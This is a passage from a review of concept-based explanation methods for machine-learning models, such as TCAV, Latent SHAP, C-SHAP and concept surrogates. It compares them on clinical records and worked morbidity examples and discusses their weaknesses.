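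Karolczak and Stefanowski's concept of "financial instability" combines an income range with a debt range. They propose that neural networks discover such ranges during training, instead of people writing them into rules by hand. For example, a network might pick out homes of at least 250 square metres, no more than 2 kilometres from the city centre and built in 2020 or later. An expert could recognise these as luxury property and conclude that the network's reasoning was sensible. If a network instead predicted financial risk from a range of applicant ID numbers and a time of day, the expert could see that it was using an unsound shortcut.

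They contrast this with TabCBM, an earlier network for tables, whose concepts are weighted selections of columns and do not specify values. They also object to defining concepts by example, because the user has to know the field perfectly and will never discover a concept that nobody has thought of.

The proposal is still a research programme. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that no existing network finds such concepts by itself across different fields. They also note a lack of tabular datasets with known concepts for testing such a network, and suggest building synthetic ones. The simulated life histories of Coupland and colleagues, with their twelve known rules, come close to this. The approach answers a different question from the doctor's, because a doctor who asks about morbidity starts with a named concept. The network might return ranges that have no clinical name, since Karolczak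 and Stefanowski do not always require a discovered combination to be understandable at once.

### Labelled example patients

Experts can recognise cases of many latent concepts that nobody can define with a formula. For these concepts, the user supplies examples of patients to whom the concept applies and others for comparison, as in the method of Kim and colleagues. A computer then learns what separates the two groups.

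The choice of examples can greatly affect the explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled photographs. The main concepts behind the prediction "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with the first collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with the second.

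Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept activation vectors, directions in a network's internal values that separate examples of a concept from other images. For each of 32 concepts, they obtained one vector from each collection and measured the similarity of the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average was only 0.078, although the vectors identified their concepts well, with a mean AUC above 0.85. Many directions in a large layer can separate the same examples, so the low similarity does not prove that the collections expressed different concepts, but a user would still have received a different explanation from each. They suspect that the make-up of the collections caused the difference. Dogs, for instance, appeared in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data.

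A second problem, which applies equally to patients, is that the concepts in an explanation were often harder to learn than the outcome they were supposed to explain. One experiment explained "bathroom" by concepts such as "toilet" and "shower", even though a computer recognised bathrooms more reliably than either. A concept function that often misjudges whether a patient has delirium is similarly poor evidence that a model predicts long stays by first recognising delirium.

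### Definitions learned with expert feedback

Labelling patients is slow because a clinician may have to read a whole record to decide whether a concept applies. In 2020, Lage and Doshi-Velez proposed a quicker method in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*. Their users mark codes instead of patients. This defines the concept as a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if their record contains at least one of them.

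The user starts each list with one code, such as generalised anxiety for the concept "anxiety". The algorithm finds the 5% of codes that would most improve the model's predictions if added. From these it proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on how often it appears in the same records as codes the user has already accepted or rejected. The user then accepts or rejects it. A user might reject insomnia because it is not anxiety, even if adding it would improve the predictions. After each accepted code, the algorithm retrains a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the concepts alone.

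Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this on records of 9,802 patients with depression, with 989 codes as features. The task was to predict who would be prescribed an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. After ten proposals per concept, the learned definitions classified patients correctly 77.8% of the time. A method in which users label patients reached 59.8%, and one that groups codes into topics reached 64.8%. Predictions based on the clear definitions were less accurate than those of a random forest, a standard but opaque model, at 60.6% compared with 67.0%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

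This test used a program in place of a clinician. The program accepted every code on lists that the first author had compiled with advice from a psychiatrist, and the same lists served as the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method recovers a definition efficiently when the user is never wrong. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real users would judge the codes, and note that a user might accept one that makes the definition worse.

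Clinicians took part in the work described in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026). In its system, HACHI, a large language model reads clinical notes and proposes concepts as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The team reviews the concepts after each round and changes the model's instructions. One task was to predict traumatic brain injury in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head.

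The first round had an AUC of 0.92, but the clinicians found two faulty concepts. One was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, which reflected how staff wrote notes rather than the child's condition. The other was bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually discover only from a scan. Many children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes, so this concept revealed the answer. The team reworded the questions and excluded every child with earlier scan results.

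In the second round, a normal coma score appeared to increase the risk of injury. The team then required each concept's effect to have the direction that the language model predicted. This removed the implausible result without lowering the AUC, but the same rule would also hide a real effect in the opposite direction.

### Assumptions that enter with a definition

HACHI's third round also showed that a model can work less well on one population when most of its examples come from another. Three-quarters of the children came from a hospital in Oakland, a referral centre for serious injuries, and the rest from one in San Francisco that sees a broader mix. The concept with the most weight, loss of consciousness, distinguished injured children well in Oakland but not in San Francisco. The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland and 0.71 in San Francisco, a gap that Feng and colleagues found only because they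 had checked the hospitals separately. When they gave the two hospitals equal weight, San Francisco's AUC rose to 0.80 and Oakland's stayed the same.

A published formula can also fit one group better than another. Among the veterans with myelodysplastic syndrome, 95.6% had anaemia, which is one of the 31 deficits. Anaemia therefore adds 1/31 to nearly everyone's score and does little to distinguish frailer patients from the rest, but the cut-offs do not change. A veteran with six other deficits scores 0.19 without anaemia and 0.23 with it, so anaemia alone moves that veteran into the mildly frail category.

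Sometimes the available columns measure something other than the intended concept. Lage and Doshi-Velez removed the column for sex from their data to see whether medical codes could define "female" indirectly. Their list includes codes for childbirth, mammograms and cervical screening. A woman with none of the listed codes in the two years before her first antidepressant would not count as female. The list therefore identifies patients who receive certain kinds of care, and will miss women who rarely see a doctor.

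Sick days in the running example have the same weakness. If the column comes from employers' records, it depends on having a job as well as on being ill. Suppose two 70-year-olds are equally ill and each has one therapy, but one still works and has 20 recorded sick days, while the other is retired and has none. The morbidity index is 6 for the first and 4 for the second, and model A outputs 12 and 0. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose that explanations should not differ systematically between groups who are alike in everything relevant to the task. If illness is the relevant factor, explanations that use this index fail that standard, because they differ between employed and retired patients who are equally ill.

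One could reply that every explanation rests on assumptions. Feature attributions, for example, need a baseline patient, and a written formula at least lets critics see that it includes sick days. This is a good argument for formulas and lists of codes, but a weaker one for functions learned from examples, whose dependence on employment could be hard to notice.

Removing the bias from the definition would not always help either. Model A responds to recorded sick days, so "the output is low because morbidity is low" correctly explains its output for the retired patient, as long as morbidity means the index. A doctor would probably take the explanation to mean, wrongly, that the patient is fairly well. If the hospital asked patients how many days they had been too ill for their usual activities, a second index based on their answers could give both patients a 6. Model A's outputs of 12 and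 0 would then show that it gives different outputs for equally ill patients.

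## Concept scores from a model's inputs and outputs

After defining morbidity, an analyst has to connect the definition to a particular model. If a vendor runs that model as a cloud service, the hospital can submit patient records and read the outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. Several methods need only the inputs and outputs. Some score the columns used to define a concept as a group, some estimate how the output changes with the concept's computed value, and some train a second model to imitate the original using concepts.

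### Scoring several columns together

The easiest way to score morbidity is to treat its three ingredients as a single feature. The group's score is then the difference between the model's outputs for the 70-year-old and the baseline patient. Model A outputs 12 if a + s + t ≥ 6 and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 4 for each of the conditions a ≥ 3, s ≥ 2 and t ≥ 1 that holds. The score is 12 for both models, so an analyst can tell that the ingredients affect the output, but not whether the model uses their total.

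Främling (2020), in *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model*, uses a different kind of group score, called Contextual Importance and Utility. The analyst keeps all other columns at the patient's values, varies the columns in the group, and records the lowest and highest outputs. The group gets two numbers:

importance = (highest output − lowest output) / (full range of outputs the model can produce),

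utility = (actual output − lowest output) / (highest output − lowest output).

Främling defines an "intermediate concept" as a name for a set of inputs. Importance measures how far those inputs could move the output, and utility measures how favourable the patient's present values are.

Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, applied the method to a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They grouped ticket price and cabin class as WEALTH, and the number of siblings or spouses aboard and the number of parents or children aboard as FAMILY. For their example passenger, an eight-year-old boy in first class with no relatives aboard, the model predicted a 63.6% chance of survival. His age had an importance of 0.642, FAMILY 0.498 and WEALTH 0.388. Both groups had a utility close to 0.5, halfway between the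 worst and best possible values.

Patil and Främling see this as an advantage over Shapley values, which measure a difference from an average or baseline. A group with an average value tends to get a Shapley value near zero, and a reader might conclude that the group doesn't matter. By the same reasoning, morbidity could get a Shapley value near zero for a patient with average morbidity, even if the model responds strongly to morbidity.

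They also stress that a group's importance is not generally the sum of its members' importances. The two are close in the boy's case, where the two FAMILY columns score 0.256 and 0.244 separately and 0.498 together. The difference is clearer in Främling's example of a model that identifies iris flowers. Petal length scores 0.638 and petal width 0.448, but together they score 0.903, less than their sum of 1.086.

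WEALTH is much less precisely defined than morbidity, however. No formula combines the boy's ticket price and cabin class into an amount of wealth, so nobody can test whether two passengers with the same wealth get the same prediction. Varying the two columns separately can also create a third-class ticket at a first-class price. Främling acknowledges that random values may produce impossible cases and suggests removing those too far from the training data.

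Contextual importance can distinguish model A from model B if the analyst also scores smaller groups of columns. Suppose each column can take its baseline value or any higher value. In model A, changing any one of the 70-year-old's columns can lower the output from 12 to 0, the full range. In model B, it can lower the output only to 8. But model C, which outputs 12 only when all three of model B's conditions hold, has the same importances as model A for every group.

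| Score for the 70-year-old | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output from all three columns together | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Importance of all three columns together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance of any two columns | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Importance of any single column | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

### Groups in additive models

In a generalised additive model, the output is a sum of separate functions of single columns, sometimes with further functions of pairs. (For a risk, the model then converts the sum into a probability.) Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026), in *The most important features in generalized additive models might be groups*, use this structure to score a group G of k columns over a whole population:

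I(G) = average over all training patients of | f₁(x₁) + … + f_k(x_k) |.

The functions are centred on zero, so each one gives how much a column raises or lowers a patient's output relative to the average. The formula adds these contributions before taking the absolute value. If one column adds 2 for a patient and another subtracts 2, the pair contributes 0 for that patient, whereas adding their separate importances would give 4. When columns share the same information, the model may split the effect among them, so each looks weak alone even though the group is important.

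Bosschieter and colleagues tested the measure on 105,336 patients who had planned hip replacements in Pennsylvania, of whom 0.3% died within 90 days. They used patients' zip codes to add facts about each neighbourhood, such as median income, the share of residents without health insurance and the share living alone. The model had an AUC of 0.76. Together, these community factors had about eight times the importance of race, and more importance than age and sex combined.

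Bosschieter and colleagues argue that a group of many columns has no unfair advantage over a single one, because a useless column's function is almost flat and so barely changes the group's score. That depends on having enough data to learn a flat function. A death rate of 0.3% implies only about 300 deaths here, so chance could account for some of the score. The columns also describe neighbourhoods rather than patients. A wealthy patient in a poor neighbourhood has the same values as a poor neighbour, so naming the group "social disadvantage" could be misleading.

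Additive models allow a better test than the group score. An analyst can use the model's functions to calculate the joint contribution of age, sick days and therapies for each patient, then plot it against morbidity. If the model depends on these columns only through morbidity, patients with the same morbidity will have the same joint contribution, and the points will lie on a single curve. Model B is additive, but its points would not lie on a single curve. This test requires access to the model's functions, which a hospital using a vendor's cloud service may not have.

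### Scores at two levels

A doctor may want a score for a group of columns and for each column within it. Calculating these separately can give confusing results, such as the highest-scoring column belonging to a low-scoring group. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2025) proposes C2FA, a method that avoids this. It fits two linear approximations to the model's behaviour around one case, one using inputs with whole groups blanked out and the other using inputs with single columns blanked out. It fits both at once, requiring each group's score to equal the sum of its columns' scores.

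Linking the two levels reduces the number of model runs needed, because each level helps to correct the other. In one test, the model had to detect whether any photograph in a set of three to five contained a cat. With 50 inputs in which regions were blanked out, C2FA identified the cat's regions about as well as the next-best methods did with 150. C2FA also did better than the other methods in most settings of a second test, on sentences and words in product reviews.

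For some models, though, the condition conflicts with the values calculated separately at each level. Suppose an analyst groups sick days with therapies and leaves age separate. In model A, neither age nor the group can reach the threshold of 6 alone, so each has a Shapley value of 6. But when sick days and therapies are treated separately, their values are 4 each, which add up to 8. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the first never includes sick days without therapies. A method that makes the two levels agree has to change the values on at least one of them.

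### Many patients with the same morbidity

A doctor who asks about morbidity wants to know how the model's output changes with that total. The model can't be run on "a morbidity of 6" directly, because it accepts only an age, a number of sick days and a number of therapies. Someone has to choose values for these inputs that give a morbidity of 6, and many different patients have that total.

Model A outputs 12 for every patient with a morbidity of 6, so the choice doesn't matter. Model B outputs 12 for the 70-year-old but 8 for the 80-year-old with the same morbidity. If these two kinds of patient are equally common and no others have a morbidity of 6, the average output is 10. If three-quarters are like the 80-year-old, it is 9. Model B's average output at morbidity 6 therefore depends partly on the hospital's mix of patients. The average also hides the most important difference here, which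 is that only model B's outputs vary among patients with this morbidity.

Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) point out in *Latent SHAP* that any concept that summarises or combines features, not only morbidity, is likely to give the same value for several different inputs and so have no inverse. For example, a SOFA score of 11 could mean failing lungs in one patient and failing kidneys in another.

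### Converting concepts back into inputs

One solution is to use a set of concepts that together retain enough information to reconstruct the input. de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, adapt Shapley values to this case. Let z(x) be the concept values of an input x, and let x̃(z) be the function that turns concept values back into an input, at least approximately. To find the value of a set S of concepts, the analyst takes the concepts in S from the case under study and the rest from another case x′, converts the mixture back into an input and runs the model f on it:

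v(S) = average over x′ of f( x̃( z(x) on S, z(x′) elsewhere ) ).

The ordinary Shapley formula then gives each concept its score. Morbidity scored zero when it was added as a fourth column, but here changing a concept changes the reconstructed input, which can change the model's output.

The analyst can replace one of the three columns with morbidity instead of adding a fourth. If a patient is described by morbidity, sick days and therapies, then a = m − s − t recovers the age exactly. The next table shows the method's results with the baseline patient as the only comparison. It includes the earlier model that returns 2a, which uses only age.

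| Model | Other columns in the description | Score of morbidity | Scores of the other columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sick days, therapies | 12 | 0, 0 |
| B | Sick days, therapies | 4 | 4, 4 |
| Age only | Sick days, therapies | 12 | −4, −2 |
| Age only | Age, sick days | 0 | 6, 0 |

This improves on group scores, because morbidity now gets 12 in model A and 4 in model B. Model C gives the same result as model B. But the age-only model shows that morbidity's score cannot be interpreted on its own. When sick days and therapies stay fixed, the only way to raise morbidity is to raise age, so morbidity is credited with the whole effect of age, and the other two columns get negative scores to compensate. If the description includes age, morbidity scores zero for the same model and patient.

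The scores of the other columns are more informative. If a model depends on morbidity as such, they must all be zero, whichever columns the analyst keeps. A non-zero score for any of them rules out that kind of dependence, as it does here for model B and both versions of the age-only model. However, some of the evidence comes from implausible or impossible patients. A morbidity of 0 with 20 sick days and one therapy implies an age of 10. If the analyst keeps age and sick days, some mixtures imply minus five therapies.

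De Mijolla and colleagues developed the method for images, where the concepts often come from a neural network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They tested the method on simple synthetic pictures of shapes, using a model that counted the white pixels in the top half. The method correctly attributed most of the model's output to the shape's vertical position and size, and almost none to its type, orientation or horizontal position.

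The compressed description separated features less well for handwritten digits. Changing one of its numbers altered both stroke thickness and the size of the holes in digits such as 6, which slightly distorted the explanation. The same could happen in medicine if a learned "frailty" number also changed with age.

They also explained a model that predicts whether people will find a celebrity's photograph attractive. Gender had the largest influence, and in the data women were more than twice as likely as men to be labeled "attractive". The explanation included a bar for everything the named attributes did not cover. A similar bar would help a doctor see how much of a prediction the listed concepts leave unexplained.

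### Estimating the output without an inverse

Latent SHAP, the method of Bitton and colleagues, needs only the concept function itself. It estimates the output for a combination of concept values from real runs of the model with similar values. In outline:

1. Take a sample of background patients and calculate their concept values.
2. Mix the columns of the patient under study with those of the background patients, run the model on each mixture, and calculate the mixture's concept values. This creates a library of concept values with known outputs.
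3. Mix the patient's concept values with those of the background patients. No input need correspond to these mixtures.
4. Estimate the output for each mixture of concepts as a weighted average of the outputs in the library, with more weight on entries whose concept values are closer.
5. Use these estimates in place of v(S) and fit the concept scores in the usual SHAP way.

In a simple example of step 4, morbidity is the only concept, the 70-year-old is the patient and the 80-year-old is the only background patient. Both have 20 sick days, so mixing their columns gives four different cases.

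| Age | Sick days | Therapies | Morbidity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 80 | 20 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 70 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

For model B, the estimate at morbidity 6 is 10, although the model outputs 12 for the 70-year-old. The two exact matches average 10, and so do the entries at 5 and 7, which are equally far from 6. For model A, both exact matches give 12, but any weight on the entry at 5 lowers the estimate. Latent SHAP replaces the missing inverse with an average over similar cases, and this average can make a model that uses morbidity look more like one that doesn't.

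Bitton and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task with eight features, where the label depended on whether the sum of the first four exceeded the sum of the last four. They used the eight principal components, which are weighted sums of the features, as concepts. All eight features can be recovered from these components, so they could calculate the correct SHAP scores for comparison. With 200 background cases, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and correct scores was 0.93, where 1 means the scores have the same proportions. A simpler method, which calculated feature scores and then converted them into component scores, did very poorly.

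They also added random errors to the concept values. The similarity stayed between 0.78 and 0.9 as long as the errors were less than 15% of a component's standard deviation and there were more than 100 background cases. Such errors matter for latent concepts because their values are always estimates. A delirium function with an AUC of 0.625, like the one Kim, Hua and colleagues obtained on their second set of records, probably has errors well above that 15% level.

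The main weakness of this test is that its concepts could be inverted, since no two inputs shared all eight values. The method is meant for concepts that can't be inverted. Another test, again on the attractiveness of celebrities, used 39 attributes with no inverse, such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings", but had no correct scores for comparison. Bitton and colleagues found that the scores matched the attributes' correlations with attractiveness, but a method could produce that match by picking up correlations that the model doesn't use. The scores also depended on the sample of background cases. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background cases but wasn't in the top nine with 150.

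*Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of Latent SHAP. It adds applications in language and cybersecurity, and a second controlled test on the same kind of synthetic shapes that de Mijolla and colleagues used.

### Concepts in time series

Hospital data often consist of repeated measurements, and a doctor may care more about a steady rise in creatinine than about any single value. Scoring each measurement separately spreads the credit for a trend over all of them. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scores the trend itself, along with other properties of the whole series.

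They split a series into six parts that recombine exactly:

series = trend + bias + scale × (low frequency + variance × high frequency).

Trend is a straight-line rise or fall, and bias is the average level. Scale is the size of the largest fluctuation, and variance describes how the size of rapid fluctuations changes over time. The low-frequency and high-frequency parts contain the slow and rapid movements. To remove a concept, C-SHAP replaces its part of the series with the corresponding part of a random training series, reassembles the series and runs the model. It averages the result over 100 replacements. Six concepts form only 64 possible sets, so C-SHAP can apply the Shapley formula without a further shortcut.

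The inversion works because the last part of the formula, the high-frequency part, is whatever remains after extracting the others. Jutte and colleagues require the reconstruction to equal the original series when all concepts are present, but they leave open whether this condition is strictly necessary.

They also describe a version for models that receive the six parts as separate inputs. This avoids inversion but requires training a new model, so it can't explain the one a hospital already has. Any loss of accuracy was small in their tests. One task was to tell from a sensor above the knee whether someone was standing, walking, sitting or lying. Models trained on the raw series averaged 75.8% accuracy, and models trained on the six parts averaged 76.9%.

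Bias and scale received the most credit in the explanations for this task. This is plausible because the average reading reflects the angle of the leg and the largest fluctuation reflects how much it moves. For predicting the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines from a pressure reading, trend was the most important concept. Jutte and colleagues did not know what the models used in either case, so the results show that the explanations are reasonable but not that they are right. The six parts also depend on the order in which they are extracted and on settings that the team chose by eye. With a different order, some of the credit for "trend" might go to "low frequency".

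### Surrogates built from concepts

An analyst can also avoid the inversion problem by training a surrogate model to predict the original model's outputs from concept values. The analyst then reads the surrogate as an explanation, without having to turn concepts back into inputs.

Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptDistil*, built such a surrogate for detecting fraud in online shopping. It has two connected parts, both neural networks. One estimates the probability that each concept, such as a known pattern of fraud, applies to a transaction. The other gives each concept a weight, and the predicted fraud score is the weighted sum

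score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K,

where c₁ to c_K are the concept probabilities and the weights α₁ to α_K are positive and add up to 1. An analyst sees which concepts apply to a transaction and how much each contributes to the score. (A later method, DiConStruct, also models how the concepts affect one another.)

Training minimises λ × (error in imitating the original score) + (1 − λ) × (error in predicting the concepts), and the developers choose λ to weight the two tasks. Fraud analysts labelled the concepts in a small set of transactions. Bento and colleagues used those labels to train other models, which then supplied approximate labels for the 460,000 transactions in the training set. The researchers measured fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's and the original model's scores.

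| Surrogate | Fidelity to a decision-tree model | Concept AUC | Fidelity to a neural network | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate the score | 93.31% | – | 98.44% | – |
| Both parts trained together | 91.43% | 76.43% | 97.10% | 77.16% |
| Concepts first, then weights | 88.07% | 78.12% | 94.73% | 78.12% |

The last two rows show that training both parts together improves the imitation but makes the concept estimates agree less well with the fraud analysts. Bento and colleagues call this "task contamination", because training to match the score can change what the network has learned about the concepts. An explanation might then use a concept's name for something that no longer matches the concept. Training the concepts first prevents this but reduces fidelity somewhat.

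A fidelity of 91.43% means the surrogate's scores differ from the original scores by about 0.086 on average. Whether this is good depends on how much the original scores vary. If they all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a surrogate that always output 0.5 would have a fidelity of at least 90% without using any concept.

A more serious weakness is that the network that sets the weights receives the raw transaction, including everything the concepts leave out. Suppose one concept has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Equal weights give a score of 0.5, and weights of 7/8 and 1/8 give 0.8. By adjusting the weights, the surrogate can produce any score between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the two concepts mean. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that the concepts contain the information behind the score.

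*Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* (Elshawi and Al-Mallah, 2022) introduces CLEF, a method designed for medical records of heart and lung fitness. CLEF first converts the columns into concepts with definitions that a clinician can inspect. For each patient, it then fits a separate surrogate, a simple model such as a linear formula or a decision tree, to the original model's outputs for cases near that patient. The fit balances closeness to those outputs against the complexity of the explanation. In the paper's example, the original model predicts a high risk of death, and the explanation attributes this prediction to hypertension, obesity and fitness.

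Unlike methods that work from labelled example patients, CLEF does not require clinicians to collect examples for every concept or guess in advance which concepts to ask about. Elshawi and Al-Mallah report that feedback from simulated users produced definitions closer to the true ones than methods that used hand-labelled or automatically extracted concepts. This is evidence that the concepts have the intended meaning, but it does not show how closely the local surrogate follows the mortality model.

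CLEF also suggests the smallest change in a patient's concepts that would change the prediction. This raises the inversion problem again, because a change in a concept can correspond to several changes in the columns. Suppose the explanation for the 80-year-old with 20 sick days and no therapies is that a morbidity of 5 instead of 6 would lower the risk. Model B still predicts a risk of 8 for a patient who is ten years younger but otherwise the same, but it predicts 4 for one with ten fewer sick days. A doctor acting on this explanation would need to know which change in the columns it refers to.

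### When a surrogate uses something the model does not

Even a high-fidelity surrogate may reach its answers differently from the original model. Cynthia Rudin and David Carlson make this objection in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had fitted its own statistical model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin and Carlson argue that this doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that captures the effects of those two imperfectly can give some weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

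The same thing can happen with morbidity. If sick days and therapies rose steadily with age in a hospital, so that s + t equaled a for every patient, morbidity would always be 2a. A surrogate that outputs morbidity would then match the age-only model for every patient in the hospital, with a fidelity of 100%, but its explanation would be wrong for all of them. The error would show only for someone like the 50-year-old with 30 sick days and two therapies, for whom the surrogate outputs 6 and the model outputs 2.

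The objection needs qualifying when the variable is a composite concept. Model A never receives morbidity as an input either, but its output depends only on morbidity, so a surrogate that uses morbidity describes it perfectly. A surrogate is therefore not necessarily wrong if it uses a concept absent from the model's inputs, but its success may come entirely from correlations among the patients on whom the analyst tested it.

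High fidelity on ordinary patients cannot rule this out, even if the figure rises when more of them are tested. The analyst can instead find or construct patients whose morbidity is unusual for their age, and check the surrogate on them separately. The model may behave unusually on constructed patients if they are unlike its training data. Real ones may be scarce, but a hospital with access only to a vendor's cloud service can still submit them and compare the outputs.

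## Finding a concept inside a neural network

If a hospital runs its own neural network, an analyst can read the numbers the network computes between the input columns and the predicted risk, as well as submit patients and compare outputs. The network computes these numbers, called activations, in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. Nobody assigned meanings to the activations, but training may have produced a combination of them that rises and falls with morbidity or kidney failure.

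### Testing with concept activation vectors

Much of the work on finding such combinations goes back to a method from Kim and colleagues called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether a network's predictions of "zebra" depend on stripes, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a comparison set of random photographs.
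2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. A classifier used in this way is called a probe, and its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the concept's examples. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept activation vector, v.
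5. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how fast the output for "zebra" changes when the activations move slightly along v. This directional derivative is S = ∇h · v, where h is the part of the network between the chosen layer and the output, and ∇h lists the slope of h with respect to each activation.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
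7. Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random comparison set each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

The last step is necessary because a classifier will find some direction for any set of examples, including photographs chosen at random. In one layer, for instance, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its scores varied too much to pass the test.

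For example, suppose a layer has two activations, p and q, the rest of the network outputs 5p − q², and the concept's vector is (0.6, 0.8). The output's slopes with respect to p and q are 5 and −2q, so the sensitivity is S = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2q) = 3 − 1.6q. Four patients with q equal to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have sensitivities of 2.2, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score depends only on the signs, so it would still be 3/4 if the three positive sensitivities were a hundred times smaller.

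The examples in step 1 may come from outside the network's training data, and nobody has to choose the concept before training. Kim and colleagues took some of their examples from an image search engine, and 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than other concepts for the class "dumbbell". A hospital could similarly use patients from a bedside study of delirium as examples for a mortality model trained elsewhere, provided the study recorded the columns the model requires.

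Kim and colleagues checked the scores against a known answer by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. The share of wrong captions differed between networks. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to see whether it had relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

They also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. At grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also had a fairly high score. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysm less weight.

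### Kidney injury in hospital records

Mincu and colleagues extended TCAV to hospital stays, using the records of 47,296 adults in the intensive-care database MIMIC-III. Their model was a recurrent network, which processes a stay one hour at a time and carries information forward from earlier hours. Every hour, it estimated the risk of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours, with an AUC of 0.798.

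A photograph has one set of activations per layer, but a hospital stay has a new set every hour, so the team had to decide which hours represent a concept. A probe trained only on the hour of the kidney injury was about 91% accurate in the first layer. When they applied it to every hour of other patients' stays, it detected only about 30% of the hours from patients with the injury. Part of that drop is unsurprising because hours long before the injury also counted as positive. Probes trained on all of the last 24 hours generalised better, and the team preferred them.

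The researchers used simple rules to define four concepts, and chose comparison patients who were similar in age, sex, length of stay, timing of the injury and survival. The accuracies below are for probes trained on the last 24 hours, and guessing would score 50%.

| Concept | Patients with the concept | Comparison patients | Accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidney function, then stage 2 injury | No kidney injury | 89%, 82%, 76% |
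| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Painkiller, then injury | Injury without the painkiller | 80%, 66%, 60% |
| Antibiotics | Antibiotic, then injury | Injury without antibiotics | 61%, 65%, 63% |
| Sex | Women with an injury | Men with an injury | 49%, 50%, 51% |

The kidney-injury concept was deliberately chosen to be almost the same as the outcome. As expected, moving the activations along its vector always raised the predicted risk. Antibiotics, which stood in for serious infection, also influenced the prediction. The painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, had only a small and less clear effect. Mincu and colleagues suggest that either the vector represents the painkillers poorly or the model makes little use of them.

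A second measure tracks whether a concept is becoming more present in a particular patient. It calculates how closely the direction of the change in activations over 24 hours matches the concept's vector. In one patient who developed a stage 2 injury, this match began to increase about 48 hours before the injury, along with the predicted risk.

The researchers also tested the approach on 10,000 artificial time series, each with ten features and two hidden concepts. Each concept, when present, added a wave to a different five of the features and determined one of two labels. The network predicted the labels with 95% accuracy. Its output for each label was sensitive to the concept behind that label and almost completely insensitive to the other. This is better evidence than the hospital results because the correct answer was known, but two concepts with no features in common are much easier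 to tell apart than infection and kidney failure.

Without concepts, a doctor in the hospital experiment would have to work with rankings of single features. The team ranked these by two standard methods, and the two lists of 15 had only urea and creatinine in common. A warming blanket came first in one list and a vitamin capsule for kidney patients in the other. The concept "infection" is more useful to a clinician than either of these, although here it means only that someone prescribed an antibiotic. Mincu and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, because an analyst could keep adjusting a concept's definition and time window until the concept appears.

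### Concepts that no single direction separates

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from the rest. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) explains why this may fail even in a network that predicts well. Consider a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layers must place the four animals so that flat boundaries separate them, but training doesn't require a single flat boundary to separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones. If the four groups lie at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, no straight line can do so.

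Another approach represents a concept by a region, which can consist of several separate clusters. It trains a classifier with a curved boundary and reports the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. These shares correlated with the proportion of each class that truly had the concept at 1.00 for images of digits, 0.99 for heartbeat recordings and 0.86 for photographs of birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores.

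The comparison is not entirely fair, because TCAV was designed to measure something else. The share of zebras inside the "striped" region indicates how many zebras the network represents as striped. It does not depend on the network's output, so it would be the same if the later layers ignored stripes.

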